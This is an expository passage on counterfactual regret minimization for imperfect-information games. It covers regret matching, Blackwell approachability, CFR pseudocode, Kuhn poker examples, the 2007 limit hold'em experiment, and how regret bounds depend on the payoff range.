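Schwarz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets*, extend the idea to games in which chance removes some of a player's actions. In backgammon the dice determine which moves are legal, and in a pursuit game a road closure may block an exit. When a player reaches an information set, they learn which actions are available there.

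One could add these chance events to the tree and run ordinary CFR, but the tree grows very quickly. Suppose a player makes three successive decisions with three actions each, and every non-empty subset of the actions can occur. In the original game the player has 40 action sequences, counting the empty one. In the expanded tree the player has $1 + 12 + 12^2 + 12^3 = 1{,}885$.

To stay within the original tree, Schwarz and colleagues assume that availability is independent across information sets and players and does not affect the payoffs. The player's strategy at a set $I$ then reduces to the overall probability of each action, averaged over the possible subsets of available actions. If folding is always available and calling only half the time, the player can call with any overall probability from 0 to 1/2. These achievable distributions form a convex subset of the simplex of action probabilities.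 The identity holds for any strategies, including those limited to these distributions.

The best fixed action may be unavailable, so the learner needs a different standard of comparison. Schwarz and colleagues compare the learner with the best fixed ranking of the actions, where the player takes the highest-ranked action available. This ranking regret equals the ordinary regret over the achievable distributions, so small ranking regrets at all information sets again imply a small total regret.

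Their algorithm, CAT-CFR, runs one learner at every information set of the original game. The learner estimates each action's past losses and corrects the estimates for how rarely the action was available. It needs the payoffs of the available actions even at sets that the player's own strategy would not have reached in that round, because the weights leave out the player's own probability of reaching each set. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the expected positive part of the total regret is at most $16\,|\Sigma_i|\sqrt{T}$, where $|\Sigma_i|$ counts the action sequences of the original game. In the example above, this count is 40 rather than 1,885.

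Averaging produces overall action probabilities, which don't tell a player what to do when a particular subset of actions comes up. A further procedure converts them into a compact list of weights, from which the player can work out a move for any subset. After this step, the bound on the duality gap shrinks only like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for the averages themselves. Schwarz and colleagues describe the bound as relatively loose, and leave open whether some form of regret matching could replace their local learner.

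## Regret matching and the CFR algorithm

The learner at each information set needs a rule that keeps its regret low whatever counterfactual values it receives. The original version of CFR uses regret matching.

Always playing the action with the best record so far is a simpler rule, but it does not guarantee low regret. Farina's *Learning in Games* (2023) gives a counterexample with two actions, whose payoffs are 0 and 1/2 in the first round. After that, the first action has payoff 1 in even rounds and 0 in odd rounds, and the second has the reverse. A player who starts with the first action gets 0 in the first round and in every later round, because the rule always switches to an action just as its payoff falls to 0. Either fixed action would have averaged about 1/2 per round. The rule fails because it is predictable. An opponent who can foresee a deterministic choice can always give that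 choice the lowest payoff, so, as Schmid notes, low regret requires randomising.

Regret matching keeps a running total $R^t(a)$ for each action, namely how much more the player would have earned over $t$ rounds by always choosing $a$. It then plays each action in proportion to the positive part of its total:

$$x^{t+1}(a) = \frac{[R^t(a)]^+}{\sum_b [R^t(b)]^+}, \qquad [y]^+ = \max(y, 0).$$

If no total is positive, any choice works, and CFR plays all actions with equal probability. On Farina's sequence, regret matching's payoff is 0.25 in round 3, then 0.33, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.39, and it keeps rising towards 1/2.

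The name "regret matching" comes from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), but the paper's main procedure differs from the rule used in CFR. In the main procedure, a player usually repeats their last action, and switches to another with a probability proportional to what they would have gained by making that same switch every time in the past. If everyone does this, the frequencies of play approach the set of correlated equilibria, in which a referee privately tells each player what to do and nobody gains by disobeying. The rule in CFR appears later in the paper as a simpler variant, with a guarantee that holds against any opponents. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that most earlier learning rules put nearly all the probability on the single best reply, whereas theirs gives weight to every action that would have done better than the actual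 play.

### Blackwell's approachability theorem

The guarantee rests on a result from Blackwell (1956), *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, about a player who receives a vector payoff in each round and wants the average to approach a given target set, whatever the opponent does. If the target is closed and convex, the player can achieve this exactly when, for every half-space containing the target, they have a mixed strategy that keeps the expected payoff vector in that half-space against every opposing action. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

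This is a much weaker requirement than having one strategy that always lands in the target. In a single round, for example, no mixed strategy guarantees zero regret, because the opponent can favour an action that the player gave too little probability.

The proof gives a method for approaching the target. If the average vector lies outside the target, the player finds the nearest point of the target and draws the boundary through it, perpendicular to the line joining it to the average. The player then chooses the strategy that keeps the next payoff on the target's side. That payoff may still land far from the target, but it cannot push the average directly away from it. Later payoffs also move the average less and less, so the distance shrinks. Kroer (2020), in *Blackwell Approachability and Regret Matching*, proves that the distance is at most $2/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds if no vector involved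 is longer than 1.

To apply this to regret, let the vector contain the regret for each action and let the target be all vectors with no positive entry. Replacing the positive entries of the average regret vector with zeros gives the nearest point in the target. The difference between the two vectors is the positive part of the average regret vector, and the strategy that keeps the next payoff on the right side is proportional to that part.

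### Proof of the regret bound

The same argument gives a short direct proof. Let $u^t$ be the vector of action payoffs in round $t$, and let

$$r^t = u^t - \langle u^t, x^t\rangle \mathbf{1}$$

be the vector of that round's regrets, where $\mathbf{1}$ has every entry equal to 1. The average of these regrets under the player's own probabilities is zero, because the player earns exactly the average payoff. So $\langle r^{t+1}, x^{t+1}\rangle = 0$. Regret matching makes $x^{t+1}$ proportional to $[R^t]^+$, and therefore

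$$\langle r^{t+1}, [R^t]^+\rangle = 0.$$

The new regret vector is always orthogonal to $[R^t]^+$, the positive part of the previous cumulative regret. This holds trivially when $[R^t]^+$ is zero.

Kroer explains the cancellation by comparing actions in pairs. For any two actions $a$ and $b$, the difference between their payoffs appears twice in the sum, with opposite signs and the same weight, the product of the two positive regrets, so the two terms cancel.

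Next, for every action, $[R^t(a) + r^{t+1}(a)]^+$ is at most the absolute value of $[R^t(a)]^+ + r^{t+1}(a)$, since replacing a negative total by zero can only raise the sum. Squaring and adding over the actions gives

$$\big\|[R^{t+1}]^+\big\|^2 \le \big\|[R^t]^+ + r^{t+1}\big\|^2 = \big\|[R^t]^+\big\|^2 + \|r^{t+1}\|^2.$$

The cross term vanishes because the two vectors are at right angles. Each of the $|A|$ entries of $r^{t+1}$ is at most Δ in size, so the squared length grows by at most $|A|\Delta^2$ per round. After $T$ rounds,

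$$\max_a R^T(a) \le \big\|[R^T]^+\big\| \le \Delta\sqrt{|A|\,T}.$$

Suppose, for example, that the regret totals are 3 and 1, so the player chooses the actions with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. If the actions then pay 0 and 4, the player earns 1 on average, and the new regrets are −1 and 3. The inner product of the new regrets and the old totals is −3 + 3 = 0. The totals become 2 and 4, and their squared length rises from 10 to 20. This increase of 10 equals the squared length of the new regret vector, 1 + 9.

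At an information set of an extensive-form game, the payoffs are counterfactual values. The differences between them are at most Δ, because the reach probability of chance and the opponent is at most 1. Adding the local bounds over player $i$'s information sets, whose number is $|\mathcal{I}_i|$, gives the bound of Zinkevich and colleagues, here for the cumulative total:

$$R_i^T \le \Delta_i\,|\mathcal{I}_i|\sqrt{|A_i|\,T}.$$

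### One iteration of CFR

For every action at every information set, CFR stores the cumulative counterfactual regret and a running sum for the average strategy. In each iteration of self-play, it turns the regrets into strategies and then traverses the whole game tree once.

```
set regret[I][a] = 0 and weight[I][a] = 0 for all I and a

repeat T times:
    for every information set I:
        total = sum over a of max(regret[I][a], 0)
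        for every action a at I:
            if total > 0: strategy[I][a] = max(regret[I][a], 0) / total
            else:         strategy[I][a] = 1 / (number of actions at I)
    WALK(root, 1, 1, 1)

for every I and a:
    average[I][a] = weight[I][a] / (sum over b of weight[I][b])

WALK(h, p1, p2, pc):        # returns player 1's expected payoff from h
    if h is a leaf:
        return u1(h)
    if chance moves at h:
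        return sum over a of prob(a) * WALK(h+a, p1, p2, pc * prob(a))
    I = the information set that contains h
    for every action a at I:
        if player 1 moves: value[a] = WALK(h+a, p1 * strategy[I][a], p2, pc)
        if player 2 moves: value[a] = WALK(h+a, p1, p2 * strategy[I][a], pc)
    v = sum over a of strategy[I][a] * value[a]
    for every action a at I:
        if player 1 moves:
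            regret[I][a] += p2 * pc * (value[a] - v)
            weight[I][a] += p1 * strategy[I][a]
        if player 2 moves:
            regret[I][a] += p1 * pc * (v - value[a])
            weight[I][a] += p2 * strategy[I][a]
    return v
```

Here `h+a` is the position that follows `h` after action `a`. The walk carries the reach probabilities of player 1, player 2 and chance down the tree as three separate products, and returns expected payoffs on the way up. Multiplying a position's expected payoff by the reach probabilities of chance and the opponent gives its contribution to the counterfactual value. These contributions add up as the walk visits the positions in an information set. The signs differ for player 2 because the walk returns player 1's payoff.

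The running sum is instead weighted by the player's own reach. The program adds the weighted term at every position in the information set, although the averaging formula counts it only once. Under perfect recall, the player's own reach is the same at all of these positions, so the repetition only multiplies the sum by the number of positions, a constant that cancels in the final division.

The order of the steps matters because if the program recomputed a strategy during the walk, after changing some of the regrets, a player could have different probabilities at two positions they cannot tell apart. Zinkevich and colleagues compute strategies during the walk, but their program deals only one set of cards per iteration, so it visits each information set at most once.

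Schmid describes a variant that groups positions by what both players can see. It passes a list of reach probabilities down the tree, one for each hand a player might hold. At the leaves it multiplies payoffs by the reach probabilities of the others, so the numbers it passes back up are already counterfactual values.

Memory grows with the number of information sets. Kuhn poker needs 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 numbers. The time per iteration grows with the size of the tree, because each iteration visits every position once. Kuhn poker has 55 positions, including the deal and the thirty leaves.

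### The Queen facing a bet

The earlier example, in which player 2 holds the Queen and faces a bet while both players choose at random, is the first iteration of CFR at that information set. For calling, the walk adds a regret of 1/8 where player 1 has the Jack and −1/24 where player 1 has the King. The total regret is 1/12 for calling and −1/12 for folding.

Only calling has a positive total, so player 2 calls with probability 1 in the second iteration. The table shows the next iterations of the full algorithm, with both players updating at the same time.

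| Iteration | Player 1 bets the Jack | Player 1 bets the King | Player 2 calls with the Queen | Total regret for folding afterwards | Total regret for calling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.42 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.48 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.42 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.08 |
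| 6 | 0 | 0.43 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.00 | −0.22 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 11 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.18 |

While player 2 always calls, calling adds no regret, so its total stays at 1/12. The total for folding changes by $(k - 3j)/6$ per iteration, where $j$ and $k$ are the probabilities that player 1 bets the Jack and the King. In iteration 2 player 1 bets with every card, so the total for folding drops by 1/3.

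Player 1 then learns that a bluff with the Jack loses 2 against a player who always calls, while passing and folding loses only 1, and stops bluffing from iteration 4. From then on, calling with the Queen is a mistake. Player 2 still makes it through iteration 9, because the total for folding has to climb back from −0.48 first. (RM+, a variant that resets negative totals to zero after every iteration, avoids this kind of wait.)

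From iteration 11, player 2 always folds the Queen, which makes bluffing profitable again. But player 1's total for betting the Jack is very negative by then, so the bluffs only return in iteration 24. The strategies of the latest iteration keep overshooting in this way.

Player 2 acts only once per hand, so their average strategy is the plain mean of the strategies used in each iteration. After 24 iterations, this average strategy calls with the Queen 37 per cent of the time. That frequency must approach the equilibrium value of one in three, because the duality gap of the averages goes to zero and player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy.

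Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, ran CFR on Kuhn poker for 2,000 iterations and measured the duality gap exactly. The gap was 0.0466 after 100 iterations, 0.0244 after 500, 0.0130 after 1,000 and 0.0090 after 2,000. It first fell below 0.01 at iteration 930 but had risen again by iteration 1,000. The theorem's upper bound is much looser. With Δ = 4, six information sets per player and two actions at each, the bound is about 1.5 after 2,000 iterations and reaches 0.01 only after about 46 million.

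Rawat also ran fictitious play, in which each player replies optimally to the opponent's average strategy. This implementation weighted all the opponent's possible cards equally, whatever the opponent had done. Its gap stuck at about 0.33, which Rawat links to the missing reach weights.

### Why regret matching and not another learner

The bound on total regret holds however the local strategies are chosen, so any learner whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ would work at the information sets.

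Hedge, the best-known alternative, has a regret guarantee that grows more slowly with the number of actions. For $|A|$ actions, the bound is about $\Delta\sqrt{2T\log|A|}$, compared with $\Delta\sqrt{|A|\,T}$ for regret matching. With a thousand actions, the factors multiplying $\Delta\sqrt{T}$ are 3.7 for Hedge and 31.6 for regret matching. With three actions, the most a player ever has in limit poker, they are 1.5 and 1.7, so regret matching's guarantee is only slightly worse.

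In return, regret matching needs no tuning. Hedge has a step size, which Schmid's version of the bound sets from the number of rounds. That number must be known in advance, and the setting assumes payoffs between 0 and 1. If the payoff range is ten times as wide, the step has to be ten times smaller. In CFR the range differs between information sets, because counterfactual values are weighted by chance's and the opponent's contribution to the probability of reaching each set. Schmid mentions ways around this, such as restarting with a doubled horizon or using a parameter-free relative of Hedge.

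Regret matching avoids this problem because multiplying all payoffs by ten also multiplies all regrets by ten, so their proportions stay the same. Each update also takes only a few additions and one division per action, with no exponentials. Zinkevich and colleagues made a similar comparison with Geoffrey Gordon's earlier Lagrangian Hedging, which has comparable regret bounds but must solve a quadratic optimisation problem in every iteration.

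### The 2007 poker experiment

Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ game states and $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ information sets. Even with only two actions per information set, storing the regrets and running sums at eight bytes per number would take about ten petabytes. They therefore solved an abstraction, a smaller game that merges similar hands but keeps all the betting sequences.

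They sorted hands by "hand strength squared", the expected square of the probability of winning once all the cards are out. Among hands with the same average chance of winning, squaring favours those whose final strength is less certain. A hand that is equally likely to end up unbeatable or worthless scores 0.5, while a hand whose chance of winning will be one half whatever cards come scores 0.25. They divided the hands in the first betting round into ten equal-sized groups, called buckets, and in each of the three later rounds divided the hands from each existing bucket into ten more. A player in the abstract game sees only bucket numbers but remembers all of them, so the game still has perfect recall. The largest abstraction had $1.65 \times 10^{12}$ states and $5.73 \times 10^7$ information sets. With at most three actions at each information set, its tables fit in less than three gigabytes.

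Time was the harder constraint, because a full walk through this tree would have taken one processor core about 33 hours at the program's speed. Each iteration therefore drew one sequence of buckets for each player at random and visited only the 18,496 states consistent with those sequences. This sampling needs its own regret analysis. With sampling, one core could do 750 iterations per second, and four processors did about 1,700.

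They measured exploitability in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the fixed bet in the first two rounds. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand. After 200 million iterations, when the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, an opponent within the abstraction could win less than 13 millibets per hand. After 2 billion iterations, which took just under 14 days, that opponent could win at most 2.2.

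| Buckets per round | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game states (billions) | 6.45 | 27.7 | 276 | 1,646 |
| Iterations (millions) | 100 | 200 | 750 | 2,000 |
| Hours | 33 | 75 | 261 | 326 (four processors) |
| Exploitability within the abstraction (millibets per hand) | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

The bottom row measures how precisely the program solved each game. It does not rank the abstractions, because each ran for a different number of iterations. When Zinkevich and colleagues plotted exploitability against iterations divided by the number of information sets, the curves for five, eight and ten buckets almost coincided. The number of iterations needed for a given precision therefore grew about linearly with the number of information sets.

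Exploitability within an abstraction assumes that the opponent also sees only buckets, but a real opponent can use every distinction that the abstraction removed. Kuhn poker gives an extreme example. Suppose the abstraction puts all three cards in one bucket, so that neither player knows their own card. Then it is an exact equilibrium for both players to bet at every chance and call every bet, because each showdown is worth zero on average and folding loses 1. The duality gap in the abstract game is therefore zero. In the real game, player 1 can pass and fold the Jack, losing 1 rather than 2, and so earn 1/3 per hand. Player 2 can also earn 1/3 by folding the Jack, so the true gap is 2/3.

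The poker programs had the same weakness. The five-bucket strategy was exploitable for only 3.4 millibets per hand within its own abstraction, but lost 20 per hand (with a margin of error of about 2) to the ten-bucket strategy over five million hands of real Texas hold'em. An older program, S2298, also played an approximate equilibrium of an abstraction, and Zinkevich and colleagues found strategies that beat it by 52.5 millibets per hand.

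Computing a strategy's exploitability in the full game was not feasible in 2007, so the evaluation relied on matches. The strategy from each larger abstraction beat those from all the smaller ones. The eight-bucket program also beat all four programs it faced from the 2006 computer poker competition, by an average of 385 millibets per hand. One of them, Monash, lost 746 millibets per hand, about as much as it would have lost by folding every hand. Matches only test a strategy against the opponents it plays, and a specially designed opponent could win more against it.

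## How the regret bound depends on the payoff range

In average form, CFR's regret guarantee for the whole game is

$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \le |\mathcal{I}_i|\,\Delta_i\,\sqrt{\frac{|A_i|}{T}}.$$

The proof uses the payoff range Δ only once, to bound the regret of any action in a single round. The decomposition then sums the local bounds over all information sets, so Δ remains a common factor. The algorithm never uses Δ, so the guarantee is the same whether or not the user knows the range.

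### From the bound to a number of iterations

Solving for $T$ gives the number of iterations that guarantees an average regret of ε:

$$T \ge |\mathcal{I}_i|^2\,|A_i| \left(\frac{\Delta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)^2.$$

Doubling either the number of information sets or the payoff range quadruples the number of iterations the regret bound requires for a fixed precision. *Generalized Sampling and Variance in Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Gibson, Lanctot and colleagues, 2012) accordingly describes this number as at most quadratic in the size of the game.

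In Kuhn poker each player has six information sets with two actions each, and Δ = 4. The constant in the bound is 4 × 6 × √2 ≈ 33.9, so each player's average regret is at most $33.9/\sqrt{T}$. This guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01 after about 11.5 million iterations. The duality gap is the sum of the two average regrets, so guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 takes four times as many iterations, the 46 million given earlier.

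Rawat's measured gaps are far below the theorem's bound. Multiplying each gap by the square root of its iteration count gives 0.47 at 100 iterations, 0.55 at 500, 0.41 at 1,000 and 0.40 at 2,000. The gap therefore shrank roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$, as the bound does, but with a constant near 0.5 rather than 67.9.

Larger poker games have wider payoff ranges. Two-player limit Texas hold'em allows at most four bets in each of its four betting rounds, and a bet in the last two rounds is twice the size of a bet in the first two. A player can therefore lose at most 4 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 24 small bets, so Δ is 48, the value Zinkevich and colleagues use. A small bet equals the big blind, the larger of the two forced opening bets. In the no-limit game described earlier, both players start with 200 big blinds and may bet all of them, so Δ is 400.

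The payoff range is 8.3 times as wide in the no-limit game as in the limit game, and from this difference alone the bound requires about 69 times as many iterations for the same precision in big blinds per hand. If ε is a hundredth of a big blind, $(\Delta/\varepsilon)^2$ is 23 million for the limit game and 1.6 billion for the no-limit game. The factor for the number of information sets, which is also far larger in no-limit poker, further multiplies the number of iterations.

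### Adding a constant, changing the unit, stretching one payoff

Suppose player 1 receives an extra 100 units after every hand of Kuhn poker. The payoffs of the best fixed strategy and of the strategies played both rise by 100 per round, so the regret stays the same. At each information set $I$, every action's counterfactual value rises by the same amount, $100\,\pi_{-i}^\sigma(I)$, so the local regrets do not change either and regret matching plays the same strategies.

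Player 1's payoffs now run from 98 to 102. Δ is still 4, but the largest absolute payoff has gone from 2 to 102. Many papers state their bounds in terms of the largest absolute payoff. Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito (2026) point out in *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* that the range is at most twice this value and can be much smaller. Someone who used 2 × 102 = 204 in place of Δ would get a bound 51 times too large and plan for 2,601 times as many iterations.

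Even the range can overstate the difficulty. If the player who holds the King collects a side bet of 100 units from the other, Player 1's payoffs run from −102 to 102, so Δ is 204. But no move affects who holds the King, so at each information set the side bet adds the same amount to the value of every action, and CFR again plays the same strategies as before. Only payoff differences that a player's own choices can cause affect the algorithm, whereas Δ also includes differences the player cannot influence.

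Multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant multiplies the regret by the same constant, but regret matching still plays the same strategies because the ratios of the regrets stay the same. Tsuchiya and colleagues call such an algorithm scale-invariant, and use "scale-free" for one that needs no advance information about the size of the payoffs. Regret matching has both properties. If the players count in cents instead of dollars, the bound for Kuhn poker becomes $3{,}394/\sqrt{T}$ cents and a target of 0.01 dollars becomes one cent, so the bound still gives 11.5 million iterations.

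The real difficulty arises when one payoff grows and the others stay the same. If player 2 in Kuhn poker wins 40 units instead of 2 when they call a bet with the King and player 1 turns over the Jack, Δ rises from 4 to 42. The other payoffs and the precision a user would want don't change, so changing the unit can't undo the effect. The bound becomes 10.5 times as large, and the number of iterations needed to guarantee that precision rises by a factor of about 110, to roughly 1.3 billion.

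In this game the extreme payoff does little harm. In the first iteration, when both players act at random, the counterfactual value of betting the Jack falls from −1/6 to −10/3, and its regret changes from +1/8 to −35/24. Player 1 therefore never bluffs in the second iteration. Not bluffing is correct, because a bluff against the King now loses 39 units more than passing and folding, while a bluff against the Queen gains at most 2.

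In other cases, an extreme payoff does slow learning. In an example from Brown and Sandholm with payoffs of 0, 1 and −1,000,000, regret matching takes hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on the action with payoff 1. The bound depends on the payoffs only through Δ, so it does not distinguish cases where an extreme payoff slows learning from cases where it does not.

### Smaller ranges at individual information sets

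The bound uses the full range Δ at every information set, but many sets have a smaller range. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (Brown and Sandholm, 2016) replaces Δ at each set with Δ(I), the range of payoffs that the player can still receive from there. In Kuhn poker, if player 1 passes with the Jack and player 2 bets, player 1 can only lose 1 or 2, so Δ(I) is 1.

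This refinement helps little in hold'em. If neither player raises in the first betting round of the limit game, each can lose at most 21 small bets rather than 24, so the range shrinks only from 48 to 42. In the no-limit game the range usually doesn't shrink before the last card, because the players can still bet everything they have and either of them may win.

The reach probability helps much more. Counterfactual values carry the weight $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(I)$, so the values of two actions differ by at most $\pi_{-i}^\sigma(I)\,\Delta(I)$. The rules of the game fix chance's part of this weight, and Zinkevich and colleagues use it to sharpen their bound for poker. All bets are public, so one can group a player's information sets by the betting so far. Within a group, the sets differ only in the cards that the player has seen, and the probabilities of those cards add up to 1. The ranges within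 the group therefore add up to at most Δ, and

$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \le \frac{\Delta_i}{\sqrt{T}} \sum_{B} \sqrt{|A(B)|},$$

where the sum runs over the betting sequences $B$ after which player $i$ has to act, and $|A(B)|$ is the number of actions available there.

The number of distinct cards does not appear in the formula. Zinkevich and colleagues explain this by imagining $n$ separate learners, each with payoffs in the range Δ. A bound on the average of their regrets should be similar to the bound for any one of them. More cards still make each iteration slower, since the program has to visit more positions.

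The largest abstraction of limit hold'em in "Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information" has $5.73 \times 10^7$ information sets, or about 29 million per player, but only 3,189 betting sequences after which a given player acts. Counting betting sequences instead of information sets reduces the constant in the bound by a factor of about 9,000, and the number of iterations needed for a given guarantee by a factor of about 80 million. Even so, the bound guarantees an average regret of 0.01 small bets per hand only after about $7 \times 10^{14}$ full iterations. The actual program, which sampled the cards, got well below that level of exploitability within 2 billion iterations.

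### The constant M

The poker bound uses only chance's part of the reach probability and requires public betting. Lanctot, Waugh and colleagues found a version that also covers the opponent's part and holds for every two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, in *Monte Carlo Sampling for Regret Minimization in Extensive Games* (2009). The proof is in the paper's supplemental material.

It begins with regret matching when the payoff range changes from round to round. If the range in round $t$ is $\Delta^t$, the earlier argument about squared lengths works unchanged and gives

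$$\max_a R^T(a) \le \sqrt{|A| \sum_{t=1}^T (\Delta^t)^2}.$$

At an information set $I$, the range in round $t$ is at most $\Delta_i\,\pi_{-i}^{\sigma^t}(I)$. The positive part of the regret there is therefore at most

$$\Delta_i \sqrt{|A_i|}\,\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^T \pi_{-i}^{\sigma^t}(I)^2}.$$

Now group the player's information sets by the sequence of actions that the player took on the way to them, and let $B$ be one group. Imagine that the player ignores everything they see and simply plays the actions of this sequence in order. Each hand then passes through at most one set in $B$, because getting from one of the player's sets to another requires a further action, which would make the sequence longer. The probability that a hand passes through $I$ is exactly $\pi_{-i}^{\sigma^t}(I)$, since the player's own actions are certain. These are probabilities of events that exclude each other, so

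$$\sum_{I \in B} \pi_{-i}^{\sigma^t}(I) \le 1.$$

The squares of these probabilities also add up to at most 1 in each round, and to at most $T$ over all rounds. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the $|B|$ square roots in the group is at most $\sqrt{|B|\,T}$. Adding up the groups gives

$$\frac{R_i^T}{T} \le \frac{\Delta_i M_i \sqrt{|A_i|}}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad M_i = \sum_B \sqrt{|B|}.$$

The constant $M_i$ takes the place of the number of information sets.

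Player 2 in Kuhn poker acts once per hand, so all six information sets share the empty sequence and $M_2 = \sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$. Player 1 has three sets at the start of the hand and three after passing, so $M_1 = 2\sqrt{3} \approx 3.46$. The table compares the resulting bounds with those from the previous subsection. For each player, it gives the constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$ and, in brackets, the number of iterations that guarantees an average regret of at most 0.01.

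| Method of bounding | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full range Δ at all six sets | 33.9 (11.5 million) | 33.9 (11.5 million) |
| Constant M | 19.6 (3.8 million) | 13.9 (1.9 million) |
| Δ times the probability of the card | 11.3 (1.3 million) | 11.3 (1.3 million) |
| Δ(I) times the probability of the card | 8.5 (0.72 million) | 7.5 (0.57 million) |

In Kuhn poker, the constant M gives a tighter bound than the simple count. The bound is looser than the one from the poker argument because the proof for M allows chance to concentrate on a few cards in any round, which never happens in a fair deal. Even with the tightest pair of constants, the bound on the duality gap after 2,000 iterations is 0.36, about forty times the gap Rawat measured.

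The saving grows with the number of cards. Lanctot and colleagues tested a version of Kuhn poker with 500 cards, in which each player has 1,000 information sets. By the same pattern, $M$ is $2\sqrt{500} \approx 45$ for player 1 and $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ for player 2, matching the values they list. The guaranteed number of iterations falls by a factor of 500 for player 1 and 1,000 for player 2.

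In general $M_i$ lies between $\sqrt{|\mathcal{I}_i|}$ and $|\mathcal{I}_i|$. It equals the lower limit when the player acts only once, like player 2 in Kuhn poker. The upper limit applies when every information set has its own action sequence, which happens when players learn nothing between their moves. Two more of the test games fall between these limits:

- In Goofspiel, a bidding game with seven cards per player, there are about 3.3 million information sets in all, and $M$ is 89,884 for each player. That is roughly a factor of 18 below the number of sets per player.
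- In Princess and Monster, a pursuit game on a graph in which neither player ever sees the other, there are about 20,000 information sets in all, and $M$ is 9,541 for one player and 2,930 for the other. Most of what tells a player's sets apart is the player's own moves, so $M$ saves little.

The value of $M$ also depends on how the actions are named. If "pass with the Jack" and "pass with the Queen" counted as different actions, player 1's three later information sets in Kuhn poker would form three groups of one, and $M_1$ would rise to $\sqrt{3} + 3 \approx 4.73$. The bound would still hold but would be weaker, so it is better to reuse names wherever the rules allow it.

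Lanctot and colleagues' constant $M$ still has one source of slack described earlier. In the example of ten successive two-way choices, each of the 1,023 information sets has its own action sequence, so $M$ is 1,023 as well. Keeping the weights from the exact identity and taking the largest weight $w(B)$ in each group $B$ changes the constant to $\sum_B w(B)\sqrt{|B|}$, which is 10 in this example. Gibson, Burch and colleagues also report a tighter bound on the number of iterations in *Efficient Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization in Games with Many Player Actions*, and that bound led them to a new sampling algorithm.

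### Why the dependence on Δ stays linear

All these refinements shrink the constant that multiplies Δ. Could a better algorithm make regret grow more slowly than Δ, for example as √Δ?

The best possible regret guarantee is exactly proportional to the payoff range Δ, even for an algorithm that knows Δ in advance. Let $V(\Delta, T)$ be the smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee over $T$ rounds when the payoffs lie in a range of Δ. Dividing every payoff by Δ lets an algorithm for the range 1 handle the range Δ. The true regret is then Δ times the regret on the rescaled payoffs, so $V(\Delta,T) \le \Delta\,V(1,T)$. Similarly, multiplying every payoff by Δ lets an algorithm for the range Δ handle the range 1, so $V(1,T) \le V(\Delta,T)/\Delta$. Together these give $V(\Delta,T) = \Delta\,V(1,T)$.

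It remains to show that $V(1,T)$ is not close to zero. Suppose a player chooses among $n$ actions, and in every round each action pays 0 or Δ according to its own fair coin. Every way of playing earns $\Delta T/2$ on average. Each action's total has a standard deviation of $\Delta\sqrt{T}/2$, and the largest of $n$ such totals typically exceeds the mean by about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations. The best action in hindsight is therefore ahead by about

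$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{T \ln n}{2}},$$

and no player can avoid this regret, since the coins are unpredictable. With Δ = 1 this is the standard lower bound for a single repeated decision, which *Lazy-CFR* (2018) extends to game trees.

The estimate is accurate when $n$ and $T$ are large. For a thousand actions it gives $1.9\,\Delta\sqrt{T}$, while the upper bounds are $3.7\,\Delta\sqrt{T}$ for Hedge and $31.6\,\Delta\sqrt{T}$ for regret matching. With two actions, any player's expected regret against the coins is about $0.28\,\Delta\sqrt{T}$, and the upper bound for regret matching is $1.41\,\Delta\sqrt{T}$. Regret matching's bound is loose in the number of actions, but its dependence on $\Delta$ and $T$ is the best possible against arbitrary payoffs.

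In self-play the payoffs come from an opponent who is also learning and whose strategy may change only gradually, so they are not arbitrary. Tsuchiya and colleagues list algorithms for games in table form whose regret stays below a fixed multiple of the payoff scale however long the players continue. The rescaling argument applies to these too, so Δ remains a linear factor, but the bound does not grow with $T$. The number of iterations therefore becomes proportional to Δ/ε instead of (Δ/ε)², and the wider range of no-limit hold'em would multiply it by about 8 instead of 69.

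### Using payoff bounds to skip actions

Payoff ranges also have a practical use in CFR, because they limit how fast an action's negative cumulative regret can rise back above zero. Regret matching gives such an action zero probability as long as some other action has positive cumulative regret. Brown and Sandholm, in *Regret-Based Pruning in Extensive-Form Games*, use both facts to skip whole branches of the game tree for many iterations.

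Let $U(I,a)$ be the largest payoff that the player can still receive after taking action $a$ at $I$, and $L(I)$ the smallest payoff reachable from $I$. The regret for $a$ in one iteration is the value of $a$ minus the value of the strategy played, so it is at most $U(I,a) - L(I)$. If the cumulative regret is $R(I,a) < 0$, it cannot become positive during the next

$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{|R(I,a)|}{U(I,a) - L(I)} \right\rfloor$$

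iterations. With a regret of −1,000 and a payoff difference of 1, the action will stay unplayed for at least 1,000 iterations.

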